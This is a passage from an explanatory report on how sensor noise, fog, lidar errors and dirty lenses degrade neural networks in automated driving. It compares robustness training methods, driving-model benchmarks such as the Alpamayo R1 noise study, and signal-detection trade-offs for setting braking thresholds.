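The evidence is weaker for fully random noise. The proof requires a flatter boundary as m shrinks. When m is 1% of the dimensions, the boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 500 times the distance to the nearest error. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10, it must be at least 15,000 times that distance. The systematic checks stopped at 1%, so they support the factor of 10 better than the factor of √n.

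The factor of 10 doesn't apply directly to accidental noise either, because nothing selects the worst perturbation. Noise that is random within a randomly chosen 1% of the dimensions typically moves as far towards the boundary as fully random noise of the same length, so the factor is again about √n. Confining noise to fewer dimensions becomes dangerous when the available directions happen to line up with the shortest path to the boundary.

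### Correlated noise and other real disturbances

Real sensor noise is rarely independent from pixel to pixel. The flat-boundary formula still works for correlated Gaussian noise if σ is replaced by s, the standard deviation of the noise along the direction to the boundary:

μ = Φ(−d/s)

For independent noise, s equals σ in every direction, but for correlated noise s can be far larger or smaller. Suppose an electrical fault adds the same random offset to all 3,072 values, still with a standard deviation of 0.1. The typical length of the noise is unchanged, but all of it lies along a single line. If that line is perpendicular to the route to the boundary, the offset never causes an error. If the angle is 84 degrees, which is still nearly perpendicular, s is 0.58 and the error rate rises from 1% to 34%. Measuring the size of the noise in each pixel is therefore not enough to predict the error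 rate.

The shape of the noise distribution matters less, because the movement towards the boundary is the sum of small contributions from many pixels, and such sums are close to Gaussian even if the individual contributions are not. However, the Gaussian approximation is worst for extreme values, and very rare errors depend on those values.

Unlike random noise, fog and steady glare shift images of the same scene in nearly the same direction each time. Fog, for example, moves every image towards a uniform grey, so a network tends to get all of the foggy images of a scene right or all of them wrong.

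Ford and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on noisy images. It correctly classified 57% of images with severe Gaussian noise, but only 10% when the noisy images had also been JPEG-compressed. The compression artefacts were hard to see and were not chosen to fool the network. A result for pure Gaussian noise may therefore not apply to a camera that compresses its images.

Many driving networks output a number, such as a steering angle, so they have no decision boundary. For small noise, the output varies with a standard deviation of about σ times the length of the gradient, which measures how steeply the output changes with the input. If the gradient's length is 20 degrees per unit and σ is 0.1, the steering angle varies by about 2 degrees. A safety limit on the error acts as a boundary. If errors of more than 5 degrees in either direction are unsafe, the noise causes an unsafe error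 in 1.2% of readings. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (Levene and Harris, 2026) proposes a way to estimate such effects without access to the network's internals. For a given perturbation of the inputs, the paper's measure suggests an upper limit on the network's mean squared error that holds with high probability.

### Errors on hard images and on easy ones

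The link between noise and adversarial errors concerns distance, and does not imply that a network's ordinary and adversarial mistakes are of the same kind. Kindermans and Staats (2022) found a clear difference between the two in *When adversarial examples are excusable*. They trained a network to decide whether a curve in a small image crosses itself. A program drew the curves, so they could supply 66 million training images with correct labels. They also estimated how much each curve would have to change before the correct answer changed, which measured difficulty independently of the network being tested.

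The network classified 98.75% of new images correctly, and its mistakes were mostly on hard ones. About 53% of the misclassified curves lay within the smallest tested distance of the true dividing line between the two classes, compared with 6% of all curves. A barely visible adversarial attack on the pixels reduced accuracy to 12.86%, causing errors on easy and hard curves alike, including curves with a large, obvious loop. When the researchers restricted the attack to changes that produce another valid curve, accuracy was 94.8%.

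The error rate on clean test images therefore can't show which images a network will get wrong once accidental noise moves them away from the training data. With such noise, the network may be as likely to miss a pedestrian in plain view as one half hidden behind a van.

Training on images with Gaussian noise removed most of the difference, raising accuracy under the same attack to 92.84%. The remaining errors were mostly on hard curves. The defence was less effective on images with four times as many pixels, where accuracy was 88.52% under an attack of the same strength per pixel. Kindermans and Staats point out that the method had also worked much less well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which have fewer training images and less clear labels.

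### A formal definition of probabilistic robustness

Probabilistic robustness is the probability that a model's output stays correct when its input is randomly perturbed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, a benchmark for comparing training methods, write it for a single input x as:

PR(x, γ) = P[f(x + δ) = y], with δ drawn from Pr(· | x)

Here f is the classifier, y is the correct answer, δ is the perturbation, and Pr(· | x) is the distribution it is drawn from. The radius γ sets the size of the perturbations. With Gaussian noise, PR is 1 − μ. Adversarial robustness, by contrast, requires f(x + δ) = y for every δ up to size γ, so the classifier fails the test if even one such perturbation causes an error, however unlikely that perturbation is.

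An estimate of probabilistic robustness is only as accurate as the noise distribution used to calculate it. If engineers assume independent noise but the camera produces stripes, the resulting probability does not apply to that camera. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) offers a conservative estimate for cases in which the distribution is unknown.

An average over many images can also hide the fact that some are much more vulnerable to noise than others. In the benchmark, a network with standard training correctly classified 97.6% of slightly noisy copies of images that it had classified correctly without noise. But the errors were unevenly spread, and the network misclassified more than 1% of the noisy copies for about one image in ten and more than 10% for one in twenty.

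Such fragile images matter in real time because successive camera images of a scene are very similar. Suppose the noise in each reading is independent, but 2% of scenes carry a 50% risk of a missed pedestrian in each reading and the rest carry none. The detector still misses pedestrians in 1% of readings on average. But the misses cluster in those scenes, so the probability of three in a row is one in 400, compared with one in a million in the earlier example of independent misses.

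The benchmark used 100 noisy copies of each image. If a network's true error rate on noisy copies of an image is one in a thousand, it has a 90% chance of getting all 100 right, so estimating the probability of a rare disaster requires other methods.

### Training against noise

Standard training adjusts a network's weights to minimise its average loss, which is large when the network gives correct answers low probabilities. Training against noise also adjusts the weights, but it changes the images on which the loss is measured.

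The simplest method adds fresh random noise to every training image. This requires almost no extra computation, but the network already classifies most noisy copies correctly, so training on them does little to reduce errors on the rare copies it gets wrong.

Risk-based training gives the harmful copies more influence. In general form, it minimises

E[R(L(x + δ, y))]

where L is the loss, E is the average over training images, and R summarises the losses over many random perturbations of one image. If R is the plain average, the method is the same as adding noise. A common alternative is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst losses. With 20 noisy copies and a tail of 10%, it would average the two worst.

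Adversarial training replaces the random perturbation with the worst one that an attack can find:

E[max L(x + δ, y)], over all δ up to size γ

For each training image, PGD might take ten small steps towards a higher loss, and the network then trains on the altered image. This pushes the boundary away from the training images, which increases d in the flat-boundary formula. A larger d should also reduce the error rate in random noise, even though the training includes no random noise.

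*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents risk-based training as a middle way between average-case and worst-case training that requires considerably less computation than adversarial training. But the amount of computation depends on the setup. In the benchmark, CVaR with 20 noisy copies per image took about twice as long as adversarial training with ten attack steps.

### What the benchmark found

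Zhang and colleagues compared 13 training methods using 229 models, 7 datasets and 10 network architectures. Adversarial training usually made networks more robust to random noise than methods designed for that purpose did. The table gives their results for ResNet-18, a mid-sized network, on CIFAR-10. The noise shifts each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.03 or 0.12. The two noise columns include only images the network classified correctly without noise, while the attack column includes all test images.

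| Training method | Accuracy without noise | Correct at noise 0.03 | Correct at noise 0.12 | Accuracy under strong attack | Seconds per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 47.1% | 0% | 3 |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 0% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.9% | 98.7% | 68.3% | 0% | 61 |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 94.9% | 46.3% | 30 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 95.5% | 44.0% | 160 |

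AT-PR, a hybrid method, runs several attacks on each image and trains on the error surrounded by the largest region of errors, since random noise is most likely to hit a large region.

Adversarial training costs 11 percentage points of accuracy without noise. The noise columns leave this loss out, because they exclude any image that the network gets wrong from the start. The researchers justify the exclusion by arguing that a stable wrong answer is not robustness. This is reasonable for studying robustness on its own, but a car that misses a pedestrian in a clean image has still missed the pedestrian. Multiplying each noise score by the accuracy without noise gives the share of all cases in which the network is right both with and without noise:

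| Training method | Noise 0.03 | Noise 0.08 | Noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% |
| Uniform random noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian random noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% |

On this measure, adversarial training is the worst choice for weak noise, and at 0.12 it only equals training with Gaussian noise, which takes much less computation. The typical size of the test noise is about 5 levels at 0.03 and 18 levels at 0.12. Photon noise at 100 photons is roughly an 11% fluctuation, which is typically about 7 levels for a pixel with a value of 60. Dim-light noise of that strength would fall towards the weaker end of the range, where accuracy without noise matters more.

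Adversarial training is even harder to justify for larger networks. The largest model in the benchmark, a vision transformer with 307 million weights, was right both with and without noise at 0.12 in 86.7% of cases after standard training, 85.6% after adversarial training and 89.1% after training with uniform noise. Adversarial training took more than eleven times as long as either of the other methods.

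Trained networks can also be less robust on new images than on their training images. For ResNet-18 at noise 0.03, the score was 11.4 points lower on test images than on training images after adversarial training, and 4.8 points lower after training with uniform noise. Measuring robustness on the training data would therefore overestimate robustness on new images, especially after adversarial training.

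### Why other results differ

Ford and colleagues found the opposite ranking for noise. Their CIFAR-10 network trained with Gaussian noise correctly classified 91.8% of images with simulated photon noise, compared with 82.8% for a network with adversarial training and 59.3% for one with standard training. Two differences from the benchmark probably explain this. They counted all test images, including those that a network gets wrong without noise, and they trained with stronger noise, whose standard deviation went up to 0.1. In the benchmark, the training noise stayed within a radius of about 0.03, while the test noise went up to four times that radius.

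Neither method removes all errors. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested a network at σ = 0.15, it was right on 99.9% of the noisy training images but only 77.5% of the noisy test images. Adversarial training can even make noise more harmful. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an adversarially trained network was right on 78.2% of images with Gaussian noise, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Other researchers had found that this network resists small attacks by using a threshold to treat each pixel as either black or white. Stronger noise can push a pixel over that threshold.

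*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes a newer method meant to keep the benefit of adversarial training with less emphasis on extreme cases. It generates harmful images with a partly random search and gives those with the highest losses slightly less weight. On CIFAR-100, a version of the task with 100 classes, the paper's larger network kept 67.1% of its correct answers at the strongest noise setting when trained this way, compared with 59.0% when trained with PGD. Accuracy without noise was about 50% for both, but accuracy under attack fell from 24.0% with PGD to 17.3% with the newer method. That trade is acceptable if the system faces no attacks.

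The reason the method works is less clear. The paper credits much of the gain to the weighting, but at the suggested setting, an image with a loss of 10 gets only 1% less weight than an image with a loss of zero. Removing the weights lowered the larger network's score by 3.1 points but did not lower a smaller network's. The partly random search may account for most of the improvement.

### Training against one disturbance can worsen another

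The fog results from Ford and colleagues are a reason to be cautious about training a camera system only on random noise. The table shows the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks under different disturbances. Each figure is an average over five levels of severity, except where marked "most severe".

| Disturbance | Standard training | Adversarial training | Gaussian noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
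| Photon noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Fog, most severe | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% |
| Low contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Low contrast, most severe | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% |

A likely reason is that a network can resist random noise by ignoring faint differences between neighbouring pixels. In fog, those faint differences are all that remains of a distant object, so a network that ignores them cannot detect it. Motion blur may be harmful for a similar reason, since it also weakens fine detail. A car's camera therefore has a trade-off at night, because a longer exposure reduces photon noise but increases blur.

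Training on a wider range of changes may avoid some of these losses. Ford and colleagues point to Stylized ImageNet, a training set of photographs that software has repainted in the styles of various artworks. Training on it moderately improved results on every disturbance in the ImageNet version of the test, at least on compressed images.

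## How much noise degrades driving models in tests

A driving model's output, such as a steering angle, a path or a list of obstacles, can be slightly wrong without causing harm. Researchers still test driving models in much the same way as classifiers, using corruption benchmarks. These add simulated disturbances of several strengths to ordinary sensor data. The best-known early example is ImageNet-C (2019), which adds noise, blur and weather effects to ImageNet photographs. Newer benchmarks cover driving sensors and conditions. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) draws on PerturbationDrive for cameras and on 3D-Corruptions-AD and MultiCorrupt for lidar. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) adds corruptions to newly recorded road footage.

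### A driving model that explains itself

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, tested Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-weight vision-language-action model from their employer, NVIDIA. The model takes several camera views and the car's recent motion as input. It writes a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking, and outputs a path of 64 waypoints, one every 0.1 s over the next 6.4 s.

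The researchers ran the model on 1,996 recorded driving clips, once with clean images and once with each of eight disturbances. Four of these were Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, 30, 50 or 70 brightness levels. Two made the images darker or brighter, and two simulated fog with a scattering formula. The mean error in the table is the average distance between the predicted waypoints and the path the car actually took. The last column compares each predicted path with the one the model predicted from the clean images.

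| Disturbance | Mean error | Explanation changed | Path moved by more than 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 m | – | – |
| Noise, 10 levels | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Noise, 30 levels | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise, 50 levels | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise, 70 levels | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
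| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

Even with the heaviest noise, the model did far better than a simple baseline that assumes constant speed in a straight line and had a mean error of 6.32 m. The researchers fit a straight line to the results at the four noise settings and estimate that every 10 levels of noise add about 5 cm of error. But the three steps of 20 levels added 6, 9 and 14 cm, so the error seems to grow faster as noise increases, and the line may underestimate the effect of even stronger noise. The photon noise in the earlier dim-light example was about 7 levels, closest to the weakest setting, where the mean error hardly changed.

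The heaviest noise did more harm in some situations than in others. The error grew by 0.34 m in clips where the car was following another vehicle, although these clips had the lowest error on clean images (1.75 m). Clips where the car stopped at signals were similarly affected.

### What a 5 m change means

The heaviest noise raised the mean error by only 15%, yet it moved 70.6% of the paths by more than 5 m. This is partly because a path can move without becoming less accurate. If the clean path ends 2 m too far along the road and the noisy one ends 2 m too short, the endpoint has moved by 4 m but its error is still 2 m.

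Priyadershi and Frtunikj apply the 5 m threshold to the norm of the difference between two whole paths, which is the square root of the sum of the squared distances between all 64 pairs of waypoints. If every waypoint moves by the same distance, the norm is 8 times that distance (√64), so the threshold corresponds to a shift of about 0.6 m per waypoint.

The paper's other figures support this reading. With the heaviest noise, the average deviation works out at about 16 m. An average distance per waypoint could not exceed 4.3 m, because the clean and noisy paths were on average only 2.00 m and 2.30 m from the true path.

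A deviation of 5 m can therefore be harmless. Two paths along the same straight road exceed this threshold if their speeds differ by just over 0.6 km/h. If the paths instead drift apart sideways at a steady rate, they end about 1.1 m apart at the threshold. This could take a car over the lane marking, but it is not the "multi-lane departure at highway speeds" that the paper associates with the threshold.

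Random sampling makes the 70.6% even harder to interpret. Alpamayo R1 chooses the words of its explanation partly at random, so two runs on the same clean images can produce different explanations and paths. The researchers reset the random-number generator before every run and conclude that sampling does not contribute to the changes, but the reset only makes each run repeatable. Noise slightly alters the probability of each possible next word, so the same random number can select a different word, which may then change the rest of the explanation and the path. Running the model twice on clean images with different random numbers would be a useful control, but the paper does not include one.

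Some results suggest that sampling has a large effect. Noise of 10 levels had no significant effect on the mean error, yet it moved 18.8% of the paths past the threshold. NVIDIA's paper on the model, *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), also reports tests of a much smaller version that generated six paths for each clip, without added noise. The most likely path had a mean error of 2.12 m, and the path closest to the true one had one of 0.96 m. If both errors come from comparable clips, these two paths were at least 1.1 m apart on average, or about 9 m in the measure used for the threshold. They are not a typical pair, because the closest path can only be picked in hindsight. Still, new random numbers alone might move a large share of paths by more than 5 m.

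The rise in mean error is better evidence that heavy noise does harm, because new random numbers alone would barely change it. Small differences in mean error are still unreliable. When Priyadershi and Frtunikj repeated the runs for another experiment, the mean error was 1.97 m with noise of 30 levels, slightly lower than the 2.01 m on clean images.

The test also ran far slower than real time. Each run took 8 to 15 s on an older processor, so the car would have passed the end of the 6.4 s path before the path was ready. This delay depends on the hardware and settings, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports 99 ms on a newer processor. More fundamentally, the test had no closed loop, because the model never controlled a car.

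### Changed explanations as a warning

The path moved by an average of 4.1 m in the paper's measure when the explanation stayed the same word for word, and by 21.8 m, or 5.3 times as much, when the explanation changed. These figures correspond to about 0.5 m and 2.7 m per waypoint. Nearly all of the changes to the explanations involved an action or an object, not just the phrasing. In one example, an explanation about keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead became one about staying in the lane because nothing needed attention.

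Priyadershi and Frtunikj then treated a changed explanation as an alarm and any movement of more than 5 m as an unsafe event. Across all eight disturbances, the alarm caught 64.7% of the unsafe events and went off in 10.2% of the other cases. It worked best with the weakest noise, where it caught 78.7% with a false-alarm rate of 4.1%. With the heaviest noise, it caught 63.3% with a false-alarm rate of 27.1%.

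At least 79% of alarms were correct under every disturbance, but the alarm added much more information under light camera noise than under heavy noise. With noise of 10 levels, 18.8% of all paths counted as unsafe, so an alarm that went off at random would be right 18.8% of the time, while the real alarm was right 81.8% of the time. With noise of 70 levels, a random alarm would be right 70.6% of the time, and the real alarm was right 84.9% of the time.

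A car cannot use the alarm in this form, because it requires a clean copy of the same images. The researchers suggest comparing explanations from successive images instead, but they have not tested this. An explanation's tone doesn't help detect corruption either, because claims that the lane was clear were worded just as confidently for corrupted images as for clean ones.

Explanations may also improve the paths. When the researchers suppressed the explanations, the mean error rose by 0.30 m both on clean images and with the heaviest noise, so the benefit does not seem specific to noise.

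### Cleaning the images first

The researchers also tried six standard ways of cleaning the images before the model received them. Five were smoothing filters and the sixth was JPEG compression. Without cleaning, the paths deviated by 21 to 24 m, depending on the disturbance. The six methods reduced this by only 0.3 to 0.7 m on average, and none of the improvements was statistically significant. (The deviations are larger than in the main test, presumably because this experiment used more sensitive clips.)

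Cleaning reduced the deviation by 9.8 m where it had been above 30 m, but increased it by 7.9 m where it had been below 10 m. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that cleaning helps when degradation is severe and does harm when it is mild. However, chance could produce the same pattern. If a filter merely causes the model to choose different words, large deviations will tend to shrink and small ones to grow.

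### Lidar errors within the specifications

Noise of 50 or 70 levels is much stronger than the noise in the dim-light example. *On the Robustness Evaluation of 3D Obstacle Detection Against Specifications* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2025) instead tested errors that a lidar can make while working normally. The specifications of three common lidars allow errors of up to 2, 5 and 10 cm. Most of the tests used the smallest of these limits, moving each point by at most 2 cm. The paper compared the output of five obstacle detectors on 3,769 scans from KITTI, a standard collection of road recordings, before and after adding the errors.

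Moving points throughout the scan changed the number of detected obstacles by up to 17.5% for PointRCNN, the most sensitive detector. The change was at most 6.8% for the detector from Baidu's Apollo driving system and 3.1% for TED, the most robust. The researchers ran each detector five times per scan and averaged the results, because some detectors give different results for the same scan.

Dark paint, which absorbs laser light, had a larger effect. The researchers simulated a change from white to black paint by removing 60% of the points on each obstacle. Detections fell by 9.8% to 23.5%, depending on the detector. A detector could therefore miss a black car that it would have detected in white, even when the lidar is working properly.

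The tests also give some evidence that correlated noise makes detectors misplace more obstacles. When Gaussian errors moved the points on an obstacle in random directions, PointPillar, another of the detectors, misplaced 2.3% of obstacles by more than 10 cm. When the points all moved in the same direction, it misplaced 5.3%. The other four detectors also misplaced more obstacles when the errors shared a direction, although the difference was small for two of them. The number of obstacles gained or lost did not rise consistently.

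Pham and colleagues also fed detection errors of the sizes they had observed into two programs that predict where obstacles will go next. The predicted paths shifted by less than 0.3 m on average, but the worst 1% of shifts reached as much as 9.77 m. Many of the large shifts came from rare detection errors of several metres. In simulation, Apollo sometimes stopped briefly for no reason, though its planned route did not change.

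An average can hide a rare, large error. If 99 predictions are off by 0.1 m and one is off by 9.77 m, the average error is about 0.2 m. A program that is off by 0.2 m every time has the same average, but its errors are too small for it to wrongly predict that a car in the next lane is about to cross the road.

### Image scores and driving results

Average scores can also mislead when they measure the wrong thing. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025) applied 32 image disturbances, each at five strengths, to two kinds of driver-assistance network. One kind labels every pixel as road, vehicle and so on. Its score is the overlap between the predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. The other kind controls steering and speed, and it drove on ten roads in each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.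 The table gives averages over the five strengths for some of the disturbances.

| Disturbance | Pixel-label score | Roads completed, Udacity | Roads completed, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Fog | 0.56 | 54% | 90% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Changed contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Greyscale | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |

Gaussian noise was among the worst disturbances for labelling pixels but did little harm to driving, probably because steering depends on the overall shape of the road, which remains visible through speckle. Removing the colour hardly changed the pixel labels but caused a third of the Udacity runs to fail. Results from one simulator also did not predict those from the other, as the figures for snow and contrast show.

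Retraining on disturbed images raised the share of roads completed from 42% to 78% in Udacity's own simulated rain, which was not one of the training disturbances, and from 14% to 57% in fog. The share also rose in clear weather, from 64% to 78%, so some of the improvement probably came from additional training in general.

The 2026 study by Lambertenghi and colleagues compared tests on recorded data with driving on a real street. The researchers first applied disturbances to recordings and measured how much a steering network's output changed. They then installed the network in a Volkswagen Passat, which drove at 20 km/h past parked cars while software disturbed the live camera images.

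Steering error on the recordings predicted driving performance poorly. Simulated raindrops caused a mean squared steering error of 0.80 on the recordings, but the car completed the route even with the strongest version. Pixelation caused an error of only 0.10, but at full strength it made the car steer too sharply and fail after 72% of the route. A filter that removes coarse image structure also caused an error of 0.10, and the car collided after 96% of the route.

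One reason is that the steering error is also an average, which can hide large individual errors. Changing the white balance caused a mean squared error of at most 0.03, equivalent to a typical error of about 10 degrees at the steering wheel, but the largest single error was about 60 degrees. Another reason is feedback, because on a real street an error can put the car in a position that was rare in the network's training data.

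The Passat also drove with a separate lidar-based system, and again the results on recordings did not match the results in driving. Randomly thinning out the points removed about a quarter of the detections on recordings, but the car completed the route. Impulse noise, which displaces scattered points, left 96% of the detections intact, but the car failed at all three strengths. The researchers noticed that vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections and reappeared, which may have disrupted the planner. They drove nearly every setting only once, so chance may explain some of the failures, but there are too many mismatches for it to explain them all.

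### Dirty and frosted cameras

*PriorEye* (Yeon, Ramtoula and De Martini, 2026) tested end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data directly into a path. They overlaid images of dirt and frost from a real camera on the network's input. The network's score, which combines safety, progress and comfort, fell from 44.9 to 40.0 with fingerprints, 34.6 with frost and 21.0 with heavy mud. Across five kinds of contamination, the loss averaged 20.6% and ranged from 5.8% for light mud to 53.2% for heavy mud.

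The researchers then gave the network stored street-level photographs of the route ahead. This reduced the average loss to 13.9% and raised the score with heavy mud from 21.0 to 32.8, but the percentage loss from frost hardly changed. Like maps, stored photographs do not show the pedestrians who are there now, so a better score with a muddy lens does not necessarily mean the car will avoid people.

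### When simulated noise differs from real noise

Simulated noise can be too strong. Pham and colleagues note that earlier lidar tests moved points by at least 2 cm along a single axis, whereas they limited the total movement to 2 cm in their own tests. In the 2025 simulator study, Lambertenghi and colleagues increased each image disturbance until they could no longer understand the scene, then used the level just below that as the maximum. This scale is based on human eyesight and doesn't measure how often a camera on the road reaches each level.

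Simulated noise can also be too mild, especially if it leaves out correlation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj acknowledge that they disturbed each image independently, although real degradation is correlated over time. *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* (2026) comes closer to a dirty lens or steady fog by applying the same type of corruption to every image along a simulated route. Disturbances may also be worse in combination. In preliminary tests by Pham and colleagues, range errors and changes in reflectivity together caused larger deviations than either did alone.

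Test results for the same disturbance can depend on how it is simulated. *Lost in Fog* represents sun glare by making the whole image 1.6 times brighter. In the Passat, the steering network completed the route with the strongest increase in brightness, but with a dedicated simulation of sun glare it failed about halfway at each of the three highest strengths. Three simulations of fog for lidar preserved 95%, 88% and 77% of the detections on the same recordings. The two milder ones were too slow to run in the moving car, so the road test used only the harshest, and the car failed at every strength. Simulating fog for the camera took 288 ms per image, above the limit of 33 ms, so the steering network never drove in simulated fog.

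## Deciding in time whether a reading is real

In the Passat, vehicles briefly disappeared from the detections. When a detection appears or disappears, the software has to decide whether to act on the change before anyone knows if it is real. Signal detection theory describes this decision mathematically. Radar researchers developed much of it in the 1940s and 1950s, and psychologists later applied it to people. *Beyond detection rate*, for example, uses it to study how well people sustain their attention.

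### Two overlapping distributions

Suppose a detector gives each reading a score for how strongly it suggests an obstacle in the car's path. Noise makes the scores vary. On an empty road, they follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With an obstacle ahead, they follow a bell curve of the same width with mean 6.81, chosen to match the error rates in the examples below. The car brakes if the score exceeds a threshold t.

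Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, list the four possible outcomes: a correct detection, a missed detection, a false alarm and a correct rejection. The two error rates are the parts of the curves that lie on the wrong side of the threshold:

false-alarm rate = Φ(−t)

miss rate = Φ(t − 6.81)

As before, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. At ten readings a second, four thresholds give these results:

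| Threshold | Readings with a false alarm (empty road) | False alarms per hour | Readings with a miss (obstacle ahead) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 1 in 740 | 49 | 1 in 14,000 |
| 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.6 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4.42 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.18 | 1 in 120 |
| 5.00 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.01 | 1 in 28 |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. No threshold can remove both errors because the curves overlap. Some scores occur both with and without an obstacle, and no rule that uses only the score can get all of those readings right.

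Lynn and colleagues distinguish sensitivity, which depends on how little the distributions of real signals and noise overlap, from bias, which depends on where the threshold lies. Reducing both false alarms and misses requires more sensitivity, which can come from a better sensor, a better model or more readings.

Disturbances reduce sensitivity in different ways. If fog halves the average score of real obstacles and the threshold stays at 3.72, false alarms remain at one reading in 10,000, but the detector misses 62% of readings with an obstacle. If noise doubles the width of both curves, the detector misses 6% of them and raises a false alarm about every three seconds. An engineer would soon notice the noisy detector but could more easily overlook the one in fog, because its output resembles that of a working detector on an empty road.

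### Where to put the threshold

The likelihood ratio measures how much a score favours an obstacle over an empty road:

Λ(x) = f₁(x) / f₀(x)

Here f₁ and f₀ are the heights of the obstacle curve and the empty-road curve at the score x. For the two curves above, the ratio is 1 at a score of 3.4, halfway between the means, and about 1,000 at a score of 4.42. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that, among all rules with the same false-alarm rate, a rule that acts above a fixed likelihood ratio has the lowest miss rate. Their result does not determine how high that ratio should be.

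The answer depends on how common emergencies are and how much each error costs. Let p be the share of readings in which an emergency exists, M the cost of missing one, and F the cost of braking for nothing. At a score of x, the expected cost of braking is proportional to F(1 − p)f₀(x), and the expected cost of not braking is proportional to M·p·f₁(x). Braking is therefore the better choice when

Λ(x) > [(1 − p)/p] × [F/M]

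The best threshold is the score at which the two sides are equal. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, a study of animal decisions, shows the same point on a graph as the place where the two distributions cross after each is scaled by how often its category occurs and how often a correct response to it earns a reward.

Suppose there is an emergency in one reading in ten million. If a miss is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold is 3.74. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the best threshold is 4.42. If the two errors are equally bad, the best threshold rises to 5.77, and the detector misses 15% of emergency readings. A detector tuned to make as few errors as possible would therefore be a poor choice for a car, because emergencies are so rare that missing some of them hardly affects the total number of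 errors.

The formula is hard to apply because nobody can measure M/F precisely and p changes along the route, so the same score may justify braking outside a school but not on an empty motorway. The formula also treats each reading as the only chance to react, although another one usually follows. In practice, false alarms may also become rare more slowly at high scores than a bell curve implies. With radar, for example, raising the threshold might filter out a pedestrian before it filters out a manhole cover.

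### Why most alarms are false

With its threshold at 3.72, the detector catches 99.9% of emergencies and raises a false alarm in one reading in 10,000. If 1,000 of ten billion readings are taken during an emergency, the detector catches 999 of them. It also raises about a million false alarms, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real.

The likelihood ratio gives the same answer. An alarm is 9,990 times as likely in an emergency as on an empty road (0.999 divided by 0.0001). Before the alarm, the odds of an emergency are one to ten million. Multiplying them by 9,990 gives odds of about one to a thousand after the alarm. For half of all alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one reading in ten million.

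The car may still be right to brake at every alarm. It would make about a thousand needless stops for each real emergency, which is worthwhile if missing an emergency is more than a thousand times as bad as stopping needlessly. But 3.6 needless stops an hour would be intolerable on a motorway, and many drivers would presumably switch the system off.

### Waiting for more readings

One remedy is to brake only after three alarms in a row. If each reading has a 10⁻⁴ chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the chance that three given readings all produce one is (10⁻⁴)³, or 10⁻¹². At 36,000 readings an hour, the system would brake needlessly about 4 times in 100 million hours.

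Suppose that a false alarm has a 90% chance of repeating in the next reading, perhaps because the same shadow is still in view. One reading in 10,000 still contains a false alarm, but the false alarms come in runs that last ten readings on average, so a new run starts only 0.36 times an hour. Of these runs, 81% (0.9 × 0.9) last at least three readings. The car then brakes unnecessarily about once every three and a half hours.

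| Rule | False alarms per hour, independent | False alarms per hour, 90% chance of repeating |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at the first alarm | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| Brake after three in a row | 0.00000004 | 0.29 |
| Brake after ten in a row | practically none | 0.14 |

Most of the drop from 3.6 to 0.3 comes from counting each run as one event. The wait itself prevents about a fifth of the needless stops, and even waiting for ten readings prevents only about 60%.

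Repeated alarms are also weaker evidence of an emergency than they seem. Software that wrongly treated the readings as independent would multiply the odds of an emergency by 9,990 for each alarm, reaching about 100,000 to one in favour after three. But a false alarm has a 90% chance of repeating, so the second and third alarms should multiply the odds by only about 1.1 each. After three alarms, the chance of a real emergency is still only about one in 800.

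Waiting for the third reading takes 0.2 s, during which the example car travels 6 m. This delay has the same effect as the two lost readings that made the car hit the pedestrian in the earlier example. The delay is longer if the detector sometimes misses the pedestrian. In fog or dim light, it might detect the pedestrian in only 80% of readings. Each miss restarts the count, so the car would then need 4.8 readings on average to get three alarms in a row.

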